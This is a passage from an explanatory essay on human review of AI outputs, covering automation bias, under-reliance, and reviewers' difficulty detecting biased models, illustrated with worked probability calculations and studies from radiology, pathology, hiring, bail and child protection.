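UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a better argument for the doctor, from Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But what to do after a diagnosis also depends on the patient's other illnesses, their circumstances and the risks they are willing to take. For example, guidelines may recommend a treatment that a frail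 patient refuses because it would mean spending months in hospital. Parsons and Rodman think someone must answer for departing from the guideline, and that a clinician who will have to do so weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

One reply is that patients can tell a model what they want, and the model can take this into account. The simulated consultations suggest that models already plan treatment well by experts' standards. However, those standards measure whether a plan is appropriate, not whether the patient would choose it after living with the consequences. Parsons and Rodman offer no evidence that a clinician's personal stake leads to better results, and a clinician with a stake may order needless tests to avoid blame.

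Their argument also sets a condition that many existing arrangements would fail. They write that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who approves hundreds of outputs a day without time to examine them signs each one but doesn't meet this condition. Leaving the final decision to such a doctor would reduce accuracy whenever they overrode a correct output, and would provide little of the judgement that was supposed to justify that loss.

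A hospital could therefore give the model more authority over diagnosis than over treatment. If the model reliably outperforms doctors, whether they work alone or with AI, on a particular diagnostic question, its answer could be accepted as final, and a clinician and the patient would decide what to do about it. This would need a trial first. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a response to the *JAMA* essay, Ranji cites the Kenyan result as a warning that better performance on a task may not improve patients' health, and asks for comparisons that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience in real care.

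Such a system would also need permission to act. Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote the essay, has joined Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter in proposing a licence for autonomous clinical AI similar to the one doctors need, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. US healthcare currently has no payment category for care without a clinician, and its regulation and liability rules assume that a person is supervising, according to epocrates.

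## Accepting or overriding a single output

A radiologist who opens a flagged mammogram has two pieces of evidence, the flag and what they can see on the image. They can over-rely on the flag by giving it too much weight or under-rely on it by giving it too little. Experiments have found both mistakes, sometimes in the same people.

### Combining a flag with the reviewer's own reading

The likelihood ratio of a finding is the share of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who have it. For a model's flag, this is:

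likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The model in the earlier screening example flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. This means that a flag multiplies the odds that a person is sick by 9. A risk of 1% means one sick person for every 99 healthy ones, or odds of 1 to 99. A flag raises those odds to 9 to 99, which is a risk of 8.3%.

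Suppose the radiologist then sees a distortion in the tissue that appears in 80% of women with cancer and 20% of women without it, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the flag and the distortion are independent evidence, the odds of cancer become 36 to 99, a probability of about 27%. With a recall threshold of 10%, the flag alone would not justify recalling the woman, but the flag and the distortion together would.

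Finding no distortion is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, which lowers the flagged woman's risk from 8.3% to 2.2%.

The 27% is too high if the model and the radiologist are reacting to the same features of the image. Of 10,000 women, the model flags 90 with cancer and 990 without. The table shows how many of them also have the distortion, first if it is independent of the flag and then if it is also what set off many of the false alarms:

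| | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged women with cancer who have the distortion | 72 of 90 | 76 of 90 |
| Flagged women without cancer who have it | 198 of 990 | 554 of 990 |
| Likelihood ratio of the distortion among flagged women | 4 | 1.5 |
| Risk given the flag and the distortion | 27% | 12% |

In the second case, the distortion the radiologist notices mostly explains why the model raised the flag, so it adds little new evidence. A lump that the woman can feel would add more, because the model never had that information.

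Reviewers who read hundreds of images a week don't calculate how much confidence their agreement with each flag should add, but they can ask whether their reason for agreeing rests on information the model could also have used. If it does, their agreement should add less confidence than a second opinion normally would.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested over-reliance on AI in radiology. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

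*Augmentation or erosion?* includes this experiment among its main evidence of automation bias. The share of correct ratings depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists incorrectly rated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated the images without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

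*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. In cases where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

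Knowing how AI can fail does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT if they wished. Half got the original suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

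Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

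This trial also had no group working without AI, so although doctors reasoned better with good advice than with partly bad advice, those given partly bad advice might still have done as well as unaided doctors. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of prompting doctors to examine AI advice more closely.

### How far people move towards the advice

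Many medical judgements are estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. Pathologists, for example, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts did this for 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. In each round, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

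Rosbach and colleagues found that AI improved participants' estimates overall but also led them to overturn some correct ones. They put this rate of automation bias at about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies of other medical specialties. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

Researchers often measure the influence of advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

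A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which family doctors gave AI estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, they used a similar statistical analysis and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

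They interpret this as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number because it was there at the start. But a weight near 0.5 may be exactly right. If the errors of the expert and the model are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (expert's typical error)² ÷ [(expert's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

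If the expert's and the model's errors are equally large, the best weight on the model's estimate is 0.5. If the expert is typically off by 20 percentage points and the model by 10, the best weight is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8, and an expert who moves only halfway toward the model's estimate relies on it too little. The 7% of overturned estimates is therefore better evidence of automation bias than the weight.

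### Doctors who kept trusting a useless classification

The experiments described so far gave doctors little chance to find out that the AI was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told doctors after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They recruited 223 doctors online for two experiments about an invented disease and drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug, and decided whether to treat each one.

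The classification was useless in both experiments. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless as well. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Slightly sensitive" | Correct rating |
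|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because the doctors gave them the drug more often. Anyone who compared only the overall recovery rates would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

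In the second experiment, doctors left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. They saw around 16 treated patients recover and had few untreated ones to compare them with. This made it easy to credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that somebody had tested the system. This explains why the doctors used the labels at the start better than it explains their ratings after 60 results. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels. But the task was artificial, and doctors in practice would also have patients' histories and other treatments to consider.

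### Rejecting correct outputs

Outside experiments of this kind, the model makes its own mistakes and is right most of the time, so relying on it too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists read 115 slides of larynx biopsies twice, once with a model's diagnosis and once without. The two readings were in random order and at least two weeks apart.

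The pathologists made 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer without the model and 312 with it. They missed the cancer in about 54 readings without the model and 35 with it. In 19 of the 35, the model had missed the cancer too, and in five of those the pathologist had recognised it when working alone. These five are the clearest cases of over-reliance. But in 15 other readings, the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, a precancerous change, even though the model had correctly reported cancer, usually with high confidence.

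These 15 are fewer than the 19 cancers that the model and the pathologist both missed, but more than the five in which the model seems to have misled the pathologist. The comparison with the five is not quite fair, because the pathologists might also have missed the 15 without the model. Still, a hospital that counted only the times the AI misled somebody would overlook these 15 cancers.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on under-reliance, in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In the four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

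The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those probabilities, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the evidence. In terms of odds, their best-fitting model was approximately:

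final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI output)^0.26 × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^0.88

If someone combined the evidence correctly, both exponents would be 1, and the likelihood ratio would account for what they had already seen. With an exponent of 0.26, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

Applying these weights to the flagged mammogram gives a risk of about 10%, whereas the correct figure is 27% if the evidence is independent. The weights come from chest X-rays, so the example only illustrates how a radiologist can take the flag into account and still give it far too little weight.

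The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the radiologist thinks this patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is higher than the average patient's risk, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence raises their own estimate, to about 59% with the estimated weights. Yet the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which would normally be a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs.

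Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher estimates than those who didn't, although correctly combining the evidence would have produced lower ones. The AI's advice made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain and more accurate when it confidently ruled out an abnormality, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

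Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason for under-reliance. The radiologists had seen 50 examples and a summary of the AI's performance, and only 16% of those surveyed considered the AI inaccurate. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) traced most of the under-reliance to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer can check too little and still give the output too little weight.

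### When doctors reject advice or ignore alerts

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) recorded what clinicians did when they disagreed with a model about an image of an ear. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the model's diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and their final answer was correct in 96% of those. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final answer was correct in 32%.

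| | Disagreements | Rejected the model | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 (17%) |

Junior residents rejected the model's output more often than senior residents did, and were right much less often when they did. The model was right in at most 71 of the 104 rejections, because in some cases both the model and the clinician may have been wrong. The rejected cases were probably also harder than average, so the clinicians' 32% accuracy on them can't be compared directly with their usual accuracy.

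After seeing the model's output, clinicians in the study changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of these cases, the model had agreed with their correct first answer, so they weren't following a contrary diagnosis. People sometimes change their minds when they look at an image again, and this can be mistaken for automation bias. It may also explain some of the 7% in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, since their experts never repeated the task without AI.

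Ignoring alerts is a more familiar form of under-reliance. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, although experts judged most of the advice appropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which evaluated the tool in 16 clinics, suggests that one reason was the minority of responses that did not fit the case. Clinicians who saw these responses said they lost confidence in the tool, and they then ignored many recommendations that would have helped.

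Doctors may also start ignoring alerts when most of them are false, as in the screening example. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one feel safer, and doctors may never find out that a patient whose alert they dismissed was ill.

### Whether bad advice from a colleague is any different

Zwaan and colleagues object that experiments on automation bias may blame AI for a weakness that has little to do with it, because bad advice from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. To test this, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary only whether it is attributed to AI or to a colleague.

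In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse regardless of the label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but its errors still made their diagnoses less accurate.

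In a larger experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. A list next to the work marked each of its five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

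The outcome was the distance between the teacher's final grade and the fair one:

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The difference for the harsh grade was 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, which is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. The difference for the lenient grade was not significant. Goulas and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI more when its error is harsh.

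Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They suggest that teachers regarded a harsh algorithm as more competent, but teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader in both scenarios. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing the grade, so the ratings may partly justify a decision they had already made.

The figures mostly support Zwaan and colleagues. Teachers left large errors in the grades even when they thought a colleague had made them, and the AI label made the problem a fifth larger in one scenario and had no measurable effect in the other. Since every teacher saw a suggested grade, the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from the advice and how many from carelessness. Earlier research by Vinas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Members of the public followed useless patient labels in much the same way, although the researchers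 had not said the labels came from an AI.

The source of advice can still matter in practice. A colleague who misreads a certain kind of image misleads the few doctors who ask for advice, while a model with the same weakness gives the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it. A hospital can also do more about a model's bad advice than about a colleague's. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a commentary on the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, points out that nobody can regulate the advice doctors give each other, but developers can change how software presents its advice.

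### What planted errors can and can't show

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study efficiently. Dratsch and colleagues included wrong suggestions in 12 of their 40 test cases (30%). If a model is wrong in 3% of cases, a radiologist would have to read about 400 images to encounter that many errors. But planting errors makes the experimental tools unusually inaccurate. Suggestions were wrong in half of the cases for the second group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and every suggestion was wrong in the grading experiment.

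These studies can estimate how often a wrong output misleads someone. They can't show whether a tool does more harm than good, because that also depends on how often it is wrong and how often it corrects the reviewer's mistakes:

errors added per case = (share of wrong outputs × share of those that mislead) − (share of right outputs × share of those that correct a mistake)

Suppose a wrong output misleads a reviewer who would otherwise have been right 40% of the time, and a right output corrects a mistake 10% of the time. Out of 100 cases:

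| | 30% of outputs wrong | 3% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool causes | 12 | 1.2 |
| Errors the tool prevents | 7 | 9.7 |
| Overall effect | 5 more errors | 8.5 fewer errors |

The same human weakness makes the first tool harmful but leaves the second useful. With these numbers, a tool does more good than harm as long as fewer than 20% of its outputs are wrong.

The 40% might change, however. Reviewers who use a reliable tool for months may stop checking it and catch even fewer of its errors. In an experiment with many planted errors, some participants may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, so the experiment could underestimate how often a rare error gets through. But in the second column of the table, the tool would still prevent more errors than it caused even if every wrong output misled the reviewer. A hospital would have more reason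 to worry if the three wrong outputs were missed cancers and most of the corrected mistakes were trivial.

Real errors also differ from planted ones because a model often fails on images that are hard for people too. A reviewer is therefore less likely to notice a real error than a wrong answer that a researcher has attached to an easy image. In the French pathology study, the 19 cancers that both the model and the pathologist missed came from only six slides, many of which had damaged tissue or cuts at an awkward angle. The model's confidence was low for all six.

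Studies of working tools give a more favourable picture. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) gave ten radiology residents the output of a commercial mammography tool without planting any errors. The residents changed their rating in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. They recognised 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious with the tool, up from 72.0% without it. But they always read the images without AI first, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The study also compared their ratings with experts' opinions rather than biopsies.

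MASAI avoided both problems through random assignment and a two-year follow-up, and still found a benefit. But it tested an entire screening arrangement, so its results can't show how often a wrong score misled a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the benefit of AI in breast screening as demonstrated, and the evidence of harm from reliance as weaker and drawn from small or limited studies.

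### Overrides by child-protection staff and judges

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a real-life experiment with planted errors. County staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's long-term risk. For some calls, the software miscalculated the model's inputs, so staff saw the wrong score.

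*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. Those decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, but the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

One likely reason is that the staff had independent evidence. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so a very low score for an alarming call would have seemed odd. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had only the image. The fault also produced erratic errors, which are easier to notice than a model's consistent bias against one group.

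The study shows that staff resisted wrong scores, but not that this made children safer. When the county doesn't investigate a call, it often never learns whether the child was in danger.

Many US courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Kentucky made such scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million cases and found that the change increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. It is hard to say whether their resistance to the scores did harm, because missed court dates and crime before trial had also risen with the extra releases.

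To evaluate individual overrides, researchers need to know what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this by comparing judges who received similar cases more or less by chance. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so researchers can observe how such defendants behave after release.

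In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Abolishing overrides would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges. A court could let only the best judges override the score, but it couldn't identify them from override rates alone.

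## Why reviewers rarely catch a biased model

A judge who overrides a wrong score corrects one case. A biased model makes too many errors for one group across many cases, and a reviewer can mistake each error for chance.

### Twenty patients in a year

Suppose a doctor sees 20 sick members of a minority group in a year. A model with a sensitivity of 90% misses 2 of them on average, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% misses 4. The number varies from year to year, however. If *m* is the share of sick patients the model misses, the chance of exactly *k* misses among *n* patients is:

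chance of *k* misses = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*)

For 20 patients, this gives:

| Misses in the year | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 39% | 7% |
| 2 or 3 | 48% | 34% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |

A doctor who became suspicious after four misses in a year would wrongly suspect the better model in 13% of years and fail to suspect the worse one in 41%. Exactly four misses are 2.4 times as likely with the worse model. If the doctor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model did badly for this group, four misses would raise that to about 21%. This is a reason to look further but far from proof.

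The doctor would need about 85 sick patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the lower sensitivity, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Seeing that many would take more than four years, and the developer may update the software in the meantime. The doctor would also need to find out about every miss. If half of the missed patients go to another hospital, the doctor learns of one miss a year with the better model and two with the worse one.

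Recruiters who see only a few candidates also can't reliably tell from selection rates whether a model is biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, discusses a model that picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could fall below a minimum set by the developer. But seven invitations can't be split more evenly than four and three. If the model picked 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the same rates would be strong evidence of a real difference, though not of its cause.

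### Reviewers with the same blind spot

A doctor might notice bias by recognising that the model has misjudged a single patient. This is harder if the doctor learned from the same cases as the model. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female means a lower risk of heart failure. Doctors trained in the same hospitals saw the same women given other diagnoses, so they may miss the same cases as the model and see no reason to question its output.

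### Explanations that didn't expose the bias

Wiens, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps clinicians recognise a biased model. In an experiment published in 2023, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician judged two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

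Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without any model, 73% of diagnoses were correct. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Model output only | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap could show that the model was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density, so clinicians could recognise the bias without counting anything. Even with the heatmap, clinicians using the biased model did much worse than they had alone. The heatmap's apparent benefit with this model was small enough to be chance, although the confidence interval includes an improvement of up to 7 points. Clinicians also had to work out what the heatmap meant and why it mattered.

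In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead showed people a chart of the AI's bias between ethnic groups. They asked 48 members of the US public to decide whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations were right half the time for every group, and a random number generator produced the charts.

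Daish and colleagues measured how far each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and report that this gap narrowed with the charts. However, participants made more decisions in the conditions with AI, and a gap measured from a few decisions is larger by chance. Someone who judges four candidates from each group without any bias will often get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table is a calculation of the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which was roughly the participants' accuracy:

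| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap found (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, and they may have narrowed only because of the extra decisions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the charts made anyone fairer, though it does show how easily a handful of decisions can look like bias.

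### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

Telling reviewers explicitly that a model is biased might help them do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Members of the public first played applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for a job, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained models to predict their performance. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" model was trained without gender or nationality.

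Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of the models, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair model that relying on theirs would not.

The professionals gave equal weight to advice from the fair model and the generic model. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

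This happened even though they didn't follow the advice closely. When a model graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over 12 pairs, that averages 6.6 choices instead of the 6 expected from an even split, a difference no recruiter would notice. Over 10,000 pairs, it is 500 extra choices for the applicants the model graded higher.

The payments gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory advice, since most would have earned more by following either model every time. Employers can create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether the final decisions had been right.

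### Biased advice about equally good candidates

The advice had a weak influence in the Commission's study, but participants in a US hiring experiment followed AI advice closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unsuitable.

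Participants therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often white candidates were in the majority:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
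| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

The moderate bias towards white candidates came from tests of three real language models, which favoured them about three-quarters of the time. Participants favoured white candidates at almost the same rate. Their choices differed significantly from the AI's rate only when its bias was total, and even then they mostly followed its recommendations.

The effect was also weaker among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link each race with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single comparison was.

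The other was a low opinion of the recommendations, which protected people only some of the time. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when the AI always favoured the group that fitted the stereotype, but by 49% when it always favoured the other group. Experience of hiring and knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

Most participants were not professional recruiters, and following the AI had no downside for them. Following a recommendation is reasonable when two candidates are equally good, so each decision was defensible on its own, and the discrimination appeared only in the totals, which no participant saw.

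### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

A reviewer who works with a biased model for long enough may also start to judge as the model does. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked students and online volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

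In the second and third experiments, participants who had used the AI kept making its particular mistake when they continued without it. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's bias.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test and warned some participants that AI can make errors. The table gives the error rates for the samples the AI got wrong:

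| | With AI | After withdrawal | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

In the third 2023 experiment, about 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing did not reliably stop them from repeating those mistakes. Doing the task alone first did not protect people either. Their error rate on these samples rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was switched on.

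The warning hardly helped while the AI was giving advice. Once the AI was withdrawn, people who had been warned seemed to carry over fewer errors, but the difference from the unwarned group was not statistically significant.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in a different task. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and working with it made their judgements more biased.

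Doctors have years of training on real diseases, and these experiments lasted minutes, so nobody knows how strong or lasting the effect would be in a hospital. If it does occur there, it would undermine one check on a model, which is to ask doctors for their opinion before showing them the output. Doctors who have used the model for a year may already have learned to make the same errors. They would then disagree with it less often, and the hospital could mistake this for an improvement in the model. Comparing the model with biopsies, or with experts who have never used it, would be safer.

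### The same advice for different patients

Doctors could also introduce bias at the last step by accepting good advice more readily for some patients than for others. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 50 US doctors. Each watched a video of an actor describing the same chest pain symptoms. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half a Black woman. They answered four questions about the case, received advice from the language model GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

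| | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 47% | 63% |
| Correct after advice | 65% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points for both patients, so there was no sign that the doctors used the advice differently for the two. The initial difference between the patients also remained, and it ran in the opposite direction from the bias an earlier study had found with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that such bias is not consistent.

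With 25 doctors in each group and a single case, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show whether doctors recognise biased advice, since GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or sex.

### Where reviewers do narrow the gap

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce a model's bias comes from child protection in Allegheny County, where staff often overrode miscalculated risk scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) reports that the workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced.

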